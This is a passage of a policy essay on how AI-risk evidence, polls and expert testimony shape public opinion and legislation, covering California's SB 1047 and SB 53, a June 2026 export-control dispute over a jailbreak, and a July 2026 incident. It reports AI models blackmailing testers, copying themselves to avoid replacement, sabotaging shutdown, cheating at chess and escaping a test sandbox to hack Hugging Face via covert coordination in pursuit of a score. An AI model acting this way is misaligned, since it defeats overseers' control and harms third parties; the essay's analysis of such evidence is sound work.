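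Other groups have adopted the format. A press release from the Center for AI Policy, *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress* (2025), describes an exhibition of live demonstrations that the group held in a House office building that February.

Not everyone who explains AI to lawmakers wants them to worry more about it. Carnegie Mellon University's *Simplifying Capitol Hill* describes "AI 101" workshops that the university runs for federal officials with Google and the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank. Tom Romanoff, the think tank's former technology director, says the workshops have no political aim and explain "exactly what AI can and cannot do". The university presents the partnership as a source of trust, but Google sells AI, and officials' beliefs about AI's limits affect which rules they think it needs.

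These accounts all record invitations, reactions and citations. Zelizer's trial would be a better model. It compared each legislator's positions on bills he had briefed them on with their positions on bills he hadn't. A group that receives more briefing requests than it can meet could choose at random which offices to brief first.

### Whom Americans say they trust

*US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that the US government forced Anthropic to disable its two newest models over a disputed method of bypassing their safeguards. Days later, on 18 and 19 June 2026, the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 US adults whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether a particular model was safe. The government was chosen by 30% and Anthropic by 14%, while 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion (Verasight,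 *June 2026 AI Survey*, 2026).

The response of the 56% is understandable, because even Anthropic received no specific details of the government's security concern, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Only 51% of respondents had heard of Claude, Anthropic's family of models.

Verasight's two write-ups of the poll show how much its message depends on the interpreter. A heading in *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) says that Americans trust the government twice as much as Anthropic to judge a model's safety. This is true of the 44% who picked a side, but the article never mentions the 56% who didn't. A later summary, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), reports the 56% first.

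Party affected answers to this question more than it affected views on who should generally have the final say in safety disputes. Among Republicans, whose party held the presidency, 38% trusted the government and 9% trusted Anthropic. When Verasight asked the general question, 53% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans chose the government. Some of the trust in the government to judge a particular model is probably trust in whoever is running the government.

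In the same survey, 89% wanted the law to require companies to disclose safety test results for their most powerful systems, and 89% wanted independent reviews before deployment. The contrast with the trust question arises partly because people could only support or oppose disclosure, whereas the trust question let them say they didn't know. An "unsure" option would probably have lowered support for disclosure, but opposition was so low that supporters would almost certainly still have outnumbered opponents. The two results are also compatible, because someone who can't interpret a test result may still want it published so that a person they trust can interpret it.

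Someone the public trusts to explain the evidence is unlikely to work for an AI developer. In Verasight's survey, 43% of respondents said the regulations that AI companies have proposed were mainly designed to benefit the companies, 9% said they were mainly designed to protect the public, and a third were unsure. This question came immediately before the one about Anthropic and the government, and may have made respondents warier of Anthropic.

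Anthropic (2026) found similar distrust in a much larger survey. YouGov asked 51,993 Americans in late 2025 whom they trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Only 15% trusted AI companies, compared with 20% for the federal government, 20% for international bodies and 43% for independent experts. A poll commissioned by an AI developer deserves suspicion, but this result is unfavourable to AI companies. Trust in actual experts may be lower than 43%, because the survey named none and respondents could imagine experts they agreed with. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that attitudes to AI were not polarised, but that trust in scientists to keep the public's interests in mind differed by party.

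Verasight also ran a small experiment on messengers. Half the sample read that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed making AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a public fund, and the other half read that "a Senator" had proposed it. Support was 64% with his name and 69% without it, a gap at the edge of the margin of error. Among Republicans, support was 48% with his name and 59% without it. If a third of each half were Republicans, the margin of error on that difference would be around 10 points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. The experiment tested support for a policy, and a name could have a smaller or larger effect on how people respond to a test result.

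### What disagreement among experts does to a listener

People say they trust independent experts most to explain the evidence, but these experts often contradict each other. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. An expert then tells her it is dangerous. This expert would say so 80% of the time if the model were dangerous and 20% of the time if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 4, so her estimate should rise to about 31%. A second expert, equally reliable and independent of the first, then says the model is safe. That has a likelihood ratio of 1/4, so her estimate should return to 10%. She would be wrong to go below 10% by treating the disagreement itself as proof that the worry was baseless.

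Suppose instead that the second expert has a stake in the answer, and would call the model safe 90% of the time if it were dangerous and 95% of the time if it were not. His reassurance is then very weak evidence, and her estimate should stay at about 30%. If listeners give both sides equal weight whenever experts disagree, interested parties can easily cancel good evidence by disputing it.

Hearings make it harder for legislators to judge what most experts think. If a committee invites one witness from each side, its members will hear an even split whether experts divide 50 to 50 or 95 to 5.

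Experts also disagree about the probability of catastrophe, and their opposing estimates don't simply cancel out. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of AI experts, contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. A listener who thinks LeCun is nine times as likely as Yampolskiy to be right should still put the chance at about 10%. One objection is that this arithmetic rewards whoever names the most extreme number. The weights therefore have to reflect something other than confidence, such as a record of accurate predictions, which nobody has for extinction.

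Psychologists have studied the effect of expert agreement much more than that of disagreement, mostly on the topic of climate change. According to the influential gateway belief model, people who learn that scientists agree become more likely to accept the claim themselves, and then to worry and support action. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* compared about 3,500 people who read a standard consensus message with a similar number who did not. The message raised estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, which put the average reader's estimate above those of about 68% of the control group. The effect was positive in every country but varied in size.

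As in Lee's study of policymakers, a rise in perceived expert agreement partly shows that people read the message, so a change in personal belief is a harder test of whether it persuaded them. Kerr and Wilson (2018), in *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, gave psychology students consensus information on climate change and genetically modified food. Perceived agreement and personal agreement rose on both issues. *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* also reports a 0.44 standard deviation increase in policy support and weaker belief that vaccines cause autism. However, its control group had only 43 people, and the drop it reports in perceived risk could be due to chance, judging by the published standard errors.

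*The gateway (mis)belief model* reports experiments in which misinformation lowered people's estimates of scientific agreement and weakened related climate beliefs. People can therefore reduce a finding's influence without refuting it, by making experts seem divided.

Expert agreement doesn't persuade everyone, because people judge the scientists as well as the claim. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024) describes an experiment with 2,545 Americans that varied the level of consensus and measured how skilled and how biased people thought the scientists were. A reader who hears that nearly all experts agree may conclude that capable people have converged on the truth, or that they are all protecting the same interest. If he thinks they would be just as likely to agree if the claim were false, their agreement gives him no evidence that it is true.

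It is hard to write an honest consensus message about AI risk. In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Either figure would make an accurate headline, and at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements. The closest thing to a test of consensus messaging on AI is a poll by AI Impacts, in which the text on expert opinion did worst and listing objections lowered estimates. A commenter suggested following each objection with a reply. That might cancel the effect of merely seeing a counterargument and leave the effect of the argument itself, or it might just raise estimates again.

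If the experts could be argued into agreement, lay people would have an easier time. Field tested something like this by having participants rate nine statements about AI risk before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts:

- an account of the problem of controlling advanced AI by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook
- Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which is mostly about other technologies
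- a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*
- for comparison, a *Wired* article on AI that avoided existential risk

Respondents' answers moved slightly towards concern, but the change could have been due to chance, and very different texts had similar effects. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text if the groups were equal, so the survey could have missed a moderate effect.

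Field attributes the small shifts to two settled worldviews, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. A simpler explanation is that essays contain arguments rather than new observations, and experts who had already considered the arguments had little reason to change their minds. One participant complained that a text offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". None of the texts reported a safety test result, so the survey doesn't show how experts respond to such results. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts at their Harvard talk, who never raised their estimates, may have been better able to weigh the objections, such as the idea that models trained on human writing will be easier to align with human values.

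Many of the experts in Field's study knew little about safety research, and those who knew least tended to be least concerned. Field infers that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, but the link is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation, had a correlation of only −0.23 with calling the risks overstated. Causation may also run the other way, since people who are already worried are more likely to learn the vocabulary. The few safety researchers in the sample, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the study, were both familiar with the concepts and worried about the risks.

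A listener who decides to trust "the experts" still has to choose which ones. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public to rate scenarios from a list of 71. The experts saw lower risks and greater benefits. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, found in 2021 surveys that graduate computing students who had taken an AI course were more supportive than the public of using AI, but not of regulating it. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues warn that a debate confined to experts can exclude the people who see the most risk and can be captured by vested interests. Deferring to AI specialists in general would therefore tend to make the public less worried, while deferring to safety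 specialists would make it more worried.

### Why results need explaining, and what explaining can hide

The case for interpreters is that people misread raw numbers, such as the 84% blackmail rate when it is reported without its scenario. Even researchers can misstate their own results when they summarise them. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but his results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well and 37% knew at least a little about it.

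However, an interpreter chooses which results to show, and this selection can remove most of a result's value as evidence even if everything the interpreter says is true. Suppose testers run 20 independent tests, each with a 30% chance of an alarming result if the models are dangerous and a 10% chance if they are safe. If one test chosen in advance gives an alarming result, the likelihood ratio is 3, and a listener who thought there was a 10% chance that the models are dangerous should raise it to 25%. But an interpreter who searches all 20 tests will find at least one alarming result 99.9% of the time if the models are dangerous and 88% of the time if they are safe. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.14, so the listener should move only to 11%, even though she is shown the same result.

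The evidence becomes informative again if the interpreter gives the full count. Her estimate should rise to about 71% if 6 of the 20 tests were alarming, and fall to about 1% if only 2 were. A developer that publishes only its most reassuring tests creates the same problem in reverse.

Leaving out the interpreters would not solve this, because testers have already chosen what to test and developers have chosen what goes into the system card. Mandatory disclosure of every safety test, which most of Verasight's respondents seem to want, would let rival interpreters work from the same complete set and catch each other's omissions.

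### Telling a good interpreter from an interested one

Lay people can't check the technical work, but they can check some things about the person explaining it, most usefully whether he reports all the results. A briefer on the shutdown test who mentions that the Anthropic, Google and xAI models never sabotaged the script when told to allow shutdown gives legislators what they need to judge the OpenAI results. If he presents only o3's results, he might be right about the danger, but legislators can't tell whether he is.

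Statements against interest also deserve extra weight. Suppose a company would admit to a serious flaw 30% of the time if the flaw were real and 1% of the time if it were not. An admission would then be 30 times as likely if the flaw were real, and would raise a 10% suspicion to 77%, while silence would lower it only to about 7%. But listeners can give a statement this extra weight only if they know what the speaker's interests are. When a company warns that its models are becoming powerful, the warning may serve its interests. When Anthropic called the vulnerabilities in the June dispute minor, its newest products were off the market, so it had a plain incentive to say so. Palisade's remark about existence proofs looks like a concession, but in context it also supports a request for money to do deeper research.

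When parties with opposed interests agree on a fact, that fact is usually safe to believe. Anthropic accepted that the disputed technique had found some vulnerabilities, but argued about how much they mattered. A reader with no technical knowledge could accept that the vulnerabilities existed and doubt only the claims about their importance.

Credentials help less than they seem to in deciding whom to believe. Field's survey suggests that skill at building AI systems doesn't make someone an expert on how they fail, but people who specialise in AI safety often chose it because they were already worried. A legislator can learn more by asking what the expert has measured on the exact question, who funds the work, and whether a developer can veto publication. Whoever explains the evidence should also be able to separate the finding from the remedy. Palisade's plan to help draft policy doesn't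 discredit its tests, but a legislator can accept its result of 7 runs in 100 and still get advice on the bill from someone else.

Finally, she can ask what result would have made the interpreter's briefing more or less worrying, and whether that has ever happened. METR gave a partial example when it warned that a sharp drop in visible misbehaviour might worry it more. METR needs a further test to distinguish real improvement from concealment, because otherwise no result could count as reassuring.

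## Lawmakers ask for evidence, 2024 to June 2026

A good way to test politicians who demand evidence, as with experts, is to ask what result would change their minds. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from AI and wrote that such a state law must be based on empirical evidence. He didn't say how much would be enough. A year later he signed a weaker bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Between the veto and the signing, several of the best-known tests of deceptive or threatening models were published, and legislative staff started to cite them.

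### A bill built on warnings

The first bill, SB 1047, would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million of computing to train. The operations threshold was about ten times what any model of the time had used, so the bill covered no existing model. Committee staff described the models it targeted as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

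In *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened the case for the bill with a letter in which current and former OpenAI employees warned of risks up to human extinction. They also quoted the 2023 letter calling for a pause and the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, and named the most famous signatories of each. Another quotation came from a think tank, the Center for a New American Security, which argued that waiting for concrete harms "will almost certainly result in regulation being too late". The Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm was one of the outside groups promoting the bill as its sponsors, so staff were partly relying on a warning from an interested party.

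The staff's discussion of the risks contains no result from a test of a model. They did use technical information to consider whom the bill should cover. Under the bill, a company that retrained somebody else's model would become responsible for it only after using about 30% of the computing power set as the main threshold. Staff noticed that this was far too high. OpenAI had said that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of words), while leaked figures put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens. A company could therefore make a safe model unsafe long before it became responsible for it. This was good evidence about the bill's coverage, but it had no bearing on whether large models were dangerous. Staff thought it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause the kind of harm the bill was about.

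The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) opens with four findings. Only one describes a danger, and it cites no supporting evidence. It states that future AI "may also have the potential to be used to create novel threats", including biological and nuclear weapons.

The Senate had nevertheless approved an earlier version by 32 votes to 1, and both houses passed the final bill in late August. Most legislators apparently considered warnings enough to vote for the bill, at least while the governor might still veto it.

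### What Newsom asked for

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and accepted that the state might need its own law. But he refused to settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", by which he presumably meant a study of how quickly capabilities and risks were growing. Such a study would still be partly a forecast, since measurements of past progress can support a claim about future models without confirming it.

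Newsom spent most of the message on a different objection, that the bill singled out models by their size and cost and ignored whether anyone used them in high-risk settings. He wrote that smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". This warning was also speculative, and he gave no study or example to support it. Opposing a costly rule may require less evidence than proposing one, but Newsom was also arguing that the rule should apply more widely.

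Newsom contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills he had signed in the previous 30 days, which dealt with "specific, known risks". By that standard, a harm must be known before the state regulates it, which is hard to reconcile with his remark about not waiting for a catastrophe.

Wiener rejected the criticism in a statement on the California Senate website, calling it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill had no basis in empirical evidence, because "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted it. Newsom had asked for observations, and Wiener cited his advisers' authority instead. Their involvement makes it more likely that the bill rested on good evidence, but it doesn't show what that evidence was. Wiener's stronger complaint was that the governor's office had not offered this input while there was still time to change the bill.

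Newsom may have had other reasons for the veto. In his message, he noted that California has 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and mentioned the danger of curtailing innovation. A governor who mainly wanted to protect an industry could also have asked for better evidence, since almost nobody objects to that request and he could decide later whether it had been met. The legislation he signed the following year gives some idea of which objections mattered most.

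### The expert report

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other experts would help the state develop what he called an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of the most advanced models, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Li led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. The group published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June.

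The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2025) described its approach as "trust but verify". According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the group relied heavily on case studies to develop principles for "evidence-based" legislation. One case was the tobacco industry, which had concealed its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. This is evidence of how companies treat unwelcome findings, so it supports a duty to disclose risks whether or not AI turns out to be as dangerous as some experts fear.

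*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised lawmakers to focus on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what people can already do with older technology such as search engines. A test showing that a chatbot can explain how to grow a dangerous virus measures marginal risk only if it also includes a group of people who attempt the same task with a search engine. The comparison is simpler for loss of control, because a search engine can't deceive the people supervising it.

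The passages that SB 53 later drew on are mostly about what a law should contain. They recommend disclosure, whistleblower protections, and a system for reporting incidents. Their wording on deception is conditional, much like the finding in SB 1047: sufficiently capable systems "may develop deceptive behaviors to achieve their objectives". Wiener took a stronger message from the report. In a statement quoted in MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, he said it showed that policymakers "must act with haste" to set reasonable limits on AI.

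### Test results enter the record

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. According to MultiState, he rewrote it in July to follow the report. He had fought for a much tougher bill in 2024, so test results published in 2025 can't have convinced him that the state needed a law, but they could have helped him convince other people.

Staff of the same Assembly committee gave them a prominent place in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the analysis for a hearing that September. In a single paragraph on loss of control they described four tests:

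- GPT-4's attempt to hire a worker to solve a CAPTCHA
- a model that was due to be replaced and copied its code onto the computer meant for its successor
- models that cheated at chess when they were losing
- the blackmail test from Claude Opus 4's system card

They also cited two demonstrations about weapons. In a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students tested whether chatbots could help untrained people create a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots suggested four pathogens and explained how someone might obtain them. In the second demonstration, researchers altered a drug-design system to reward toxicity, and in six hours it proposed 40,000 potential chemical weapons.

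Staff told legislators more about the limits of this evidence than most headlines had told newspaper readers. They wrote that the behaviours had occurred "in research settings", that experts disagreed about the danger, and that the body of evidence was "small, albeit growing". But they left out most of the test conditions. They described the blackmail case as an experiment but didn't mention that the testers had invented the affair and left the model only two options. Their account of the CAPTCHA test again omitted the help that GPT-4 had from a researcher. They also didn't report how often the behaviour occurred in any of the four tests.

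At least three of these six pieces of evidence already existed when staff wrote about SB 1047. The drug-design experiment dates from 2022, and the CAPTCHA story and the MIT class date from 2023, so a committee that wanted demonstrations in June 2024 could have found some. The blackmail test and the copying experiment were new, but the 2025 analysis has more evidence partly because staff looked for it after the governor asked for it in his veto.

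The record still included speculative warnings. Staff ended the paragraph on the four tests with the Center for AI Safety's statement, which they had also quoted in 2024.

The law itself mentions none of the tests. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, contains sixteen findings. One is that "there is concern" that advanced AI could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks. Another credits the governor's report and testimony at legislative hearings but names no result from either. Read alone, the findings suggest that test results played no part.

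One definition in SB 53 suggests that the drafters did know researchers build tests to make models deceive people. The law requires developers to report a model that deceives them to escape their controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The duty applies only when the deception happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The legislature thus distinguished deception in tests from real incidents, which many news reports had failed to do.

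### From preventing harm to disclosing risk

The legislation became weaker as more evidence entered the legislative record. The table compares SB 1047 as the legislature passed it with SB 53 as Newsom signed it.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue |
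| Central duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and release no model that poses an unreasonable risk of it | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and publish summaries of risk assessments |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

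Suppose a large developer finds that its new model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. Under SB 1047, the developer would have had to add safeguards or withhold the model, and the state's Attorney General could have sued if the remaining risk was unreasonable. Under SB 53, it must publish a summary of its assessment and the results. If its own framework forbids releasing such a model, releasing it breaks the law. But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

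The penalties differ by at least as much. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the penalty for a first violation of SB 1047 could have reached $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53. The gap is larger for bigger models.

SB 53 had been stricter earlier in the year. To meet opponents' objections, Wiener dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Bargaining with industry explains these amendments better than test results do. If lawmakers had been choosing remedies based on test results, the bill should have become tougher as the results accumulated.

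It also helps explain why Newsom signed. He had objected to SB 1047 mainly because it singled out the largest models. SB 53 has the same threshold for computing power and adds one for revenue, although Bommasani and colleagues had cautioned against thresholds based on the size of the developer. They pointed out that small companies such as China's DeepSeek can make influential and potentially risky models. Three business groups quoted this passage when they asked for further amendments. Newsom signed the bill anyway, so he was willing to accept this flaw in a law that asked less of companies. SB 53 also requires a state department to review the definitions every year in light of recent evidence, which partly meets his demand that the law keep pace with the technology.

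Companies also had less reason to resist the new bill. Anthropic supported it in a letter to the committee, and wrote that the bill would formalise practices that Anthropic and many of its rivals already followed. That makes the law easy to obey but limits how much it can change what companies do, at least until competition gives a developer a reason to publish less.

Support in the legislature did not clearly grow with the evidence. The Senate passed its first version of SB 53 by 37 votes to 0, but the final vote was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The early version of SB 1047 had passed by 32 to 1, which left few decision-makers besides the governor for test results to win over.

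SB 53 may improve the evidence for later laws. It requires large developers to publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and to say how far outside evaluators were involved. It also bans materially false or misleading statements, except those made reasonably and in good faith. But developers publish only summaries, and they may redact trade secrets and security-related information. Readers still can't check how many tests a company ran and left out. For models used only internally, companies submit their assessments confidentially to a state office.

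New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. That version was closer to SB 1047. It barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it required them to report incidents within 72 hours. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after negotiating amendments that weakened it and brought it closer to California's law. California had arrived at its weaker law after a veto and a year of expert study.

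Illinois legislators passed SB 315 before the Hugging Face incident became public in July 2026, so the incident can't explain that vote or the laws in California and New York.

### How much evidence should come first

Both California analyses discuss the problem of timing. In 2025 staff called it the "evidence dilemma", a term from the International AI Safety Report. If lawmakers act early on limited evidence, their rules may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait, a sudden jump in capabilities could leave society unprepared or make it too late to reduce the risk.

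In July 2025 the journal *Science* published a call for evidence-based AI policy by a group that included Li, Bommasani and several others who had worked on the California report. The group wanted scientific evidence to guide AI policy and wanted policy to help produce that evidence.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had answered earlier calls of this kind in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published that February. They agree that evidence is indispensable, but argue that a very high standard of proof leads lawmakers to systematically neglect some risks, because a danger that is new or hard to study will have little evidence behind it, however serious it is. They add that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s used the demand for more evidence to delay regulation. They propose starting with laws that help people find and study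 the risks.

Both camps support disclosure, so they are closer than the titles suggest. They also draw compatible lessons from the tobacco industry. The California report's lesson is that companies hid what they knew, while Casper and his co-authors stress that companies asked for more proof. A company that does both can delay regulation for a long time, and mandatory disclosure makes it harder to hide what it knows.

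What remains in dispute is whether to impose stricter duties before the disclosures come in. Part of the answer depends on what a rule costs if the danger turns out not to be real. A rule is worth having, on average, if

probability that the danger is real × harm the rule would then avert > cost of the rule

In an example with invented numbers, legislators think there is a 10% chance that a danger is real. Banning risky releases would cost $2 billion and, if the danger is real, avert $10 billion of harm, so the ban is worthwhile only if the probability is above 20%. A disclosure law would cost $50 million and avert $1 billion of harm if the danger is real, so it is worthwhile above 5%. At 10%, they should pass the disclosure law and reject the ban. If a test then produced a result three times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't, their estimate would rise to 25%, and they should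 support the ban as well.

A legislator can therefore vote for SB 53 without finding the test results very persuasive. People can reasonably disagree about the calculation, though. If the harm is human extinction, it justifies almost any precaution at almost any probability, and sceptics reply that this would let a frightening enough story replace evidence. The formula also leaves out the risk of waiting, which depends on whether better evidence will arrive before the harm does. It probably will if the danger shows up first in small accidents, but if the danger appears suddenly, Casper and his co-authors have the better argument.

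Each side can cite California's delay as support. The year after the veto brought a careful report, new test results and a law that major developers could accept. But the law left out the audits and the duty to prevent harm that the legislature had approved in 2024, and nothing in the new evidence suggested that these had become less necessary.

### The order of June 2026

The federal government moved much faster in its dispute with Anthropic and disclosed much less to the public. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain permission before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards that blocked requests in areas such as cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted for a limited group. Anthropic disabled both for all customers to comply. According to Mondaq's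 *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known use of US export controls to regulate a particular frontier model.

The evidence was a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. The government said a trusted partner had found one that gave Fable 5 the abilities of Mythos. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies the partner as Amazon. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason not to report such a problem. That makes its report more credible, though slightly less than it would be if Amazon didn't also develop competing models.

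Anthropic said that the government gave it only "verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", as quoted in LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. It argued that this was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that other public models had similar weaknesses. This argument about marginal risk is incomplete, because a bypass matters more in a model that can do more damage without its safeguards. To settle the point, someone would have had to compare what an attacker could do with a jailbroken Fable 5 and with its jailbroken rivals.

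Two days before the order, Anthropic had called for the government to have the power to block models with unacceptable risks. So it objected to the quality of the evidence and the procedure more than to the remedy.

It is hard to tell from the order how dangerous officials thought the model was, because the government was already in conflict with Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in March the Pentagon had moved to designate it a supply-chain risk. An administration that wanted to punish Anthropic might have seized on a minor flaw. But the administration also asked OpenAI, which was not part of that dispute, to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. That suggests officials were genuinely worried about what the newest models could do.

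On 26 June the department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to selected organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the key was reassuring the White House that Anthropic could limit attempts to get round the safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter to Anthropic that the company had promised to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on standards for future models. He said publicly that officials had spent two weeks analysing Fable 5 before approving it.

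He justified lifting the order by citing a review, whose results he did not give, and a set of promises. SB 53, which required only disclosure, had followed a public report and months of hearings and amendments. The Commerce Department's order took two leading models off the market for more than two weeks, based on a finding that even their developer said it had not seen in writing. Outsiders had little besides the two parties' statements to judge whether the bypass had been serious or still worked in July.

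## Public opinion after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

During the June dispute over Fable 5, outsiders had little more to go on than the two parties' claims. A month later the public got a much fuller account of an AI failure, from the company responsible, the company harmed and outside investigators. If observed events persuade people more than warnings do, opinion should have moved in the second half of 2026. Focus group participants who heard the story reacted strongly. National poll results changed much less, and those changes have several possible causes.

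### The incident and its investigations

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, attackers broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. This sequence comes from OpenAI's August technical report on the incident. The agents had escaped from the closed environment in which OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Neither company knew this at first, according to *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times about a later poll.

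On 26 August OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published their investigations. METR counted about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored, and less at stealing the answers.

The incident began as a test in which OpenAI asked its agents to hack, but they reached the systems of Hugging Face, which OpenAI had not asked them to hack. This weakens the usual objection to laboratory demonstrations, that the testers arranged the bad behaviour. One incident doesn't show how often such tests go wrong, because we don't know from it how many similar tests ended without trouble. It is also much stronger evidence that agents will do real damage while pursuing a score than that they want power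 for themselves. Someone who hears only that an AI "escaped" and "hacked" a company could easily take the incident as proof that AI agents want power.

### Executives' warnings, then the incident

The most direct evidence that the incident persuades people comes from *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the message-testing firm Engagious, which describes focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, so researchers can see which lines work. The firm ran one round on 28 and 29 July and another on 13 and 20 August.

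The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run the companies that build the technology, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident, including the escape, the hacking and the model's deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

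The firm reports "a sizable persuasive effect". Participants treated catastrophic risk as conjecture in July but found it plausible in August. The researchers concluded, to their surprise, that a real case of harm was needed to make the risk plausible. They had planned to win people's trust by discussing present-day problems before moving on to catastrophe.

The script that Engagious ended up recommending has four stages. It opens with current problems such as jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children. The Hugging Face incident comes next, as an emerging problem. Then the script turns to future dangers, from people using AI to cause a catastrophe to AI threatening humans by itself. It ends with six policies:

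- tests of AI systems by the Department of Energy
- a duty on AI companies to report worrying incidents
- a "kill switch" for use in a crisis
- stronger export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more say for citizens over data centres

The July groups had already supported all six policies, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. So the incident seems to have changed what people believed about the risk, but they already wanted rules before it happened. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly in both rounds and preferred specific measures to the general idea of "more regulation". Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them. Some conservative men worried that domestic rules would not bind China, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement.

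The comparison does not isolate the effect of replacing a speculative warning with an incident, because the two scripts also differed in other ways. The August version admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction and Hollywood, which may have disarmed sceptics before they could raise the objection. Participants did mention *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*. The firm also replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber, which had been unpersuasive because users didn't think it applied to them, with a claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better.

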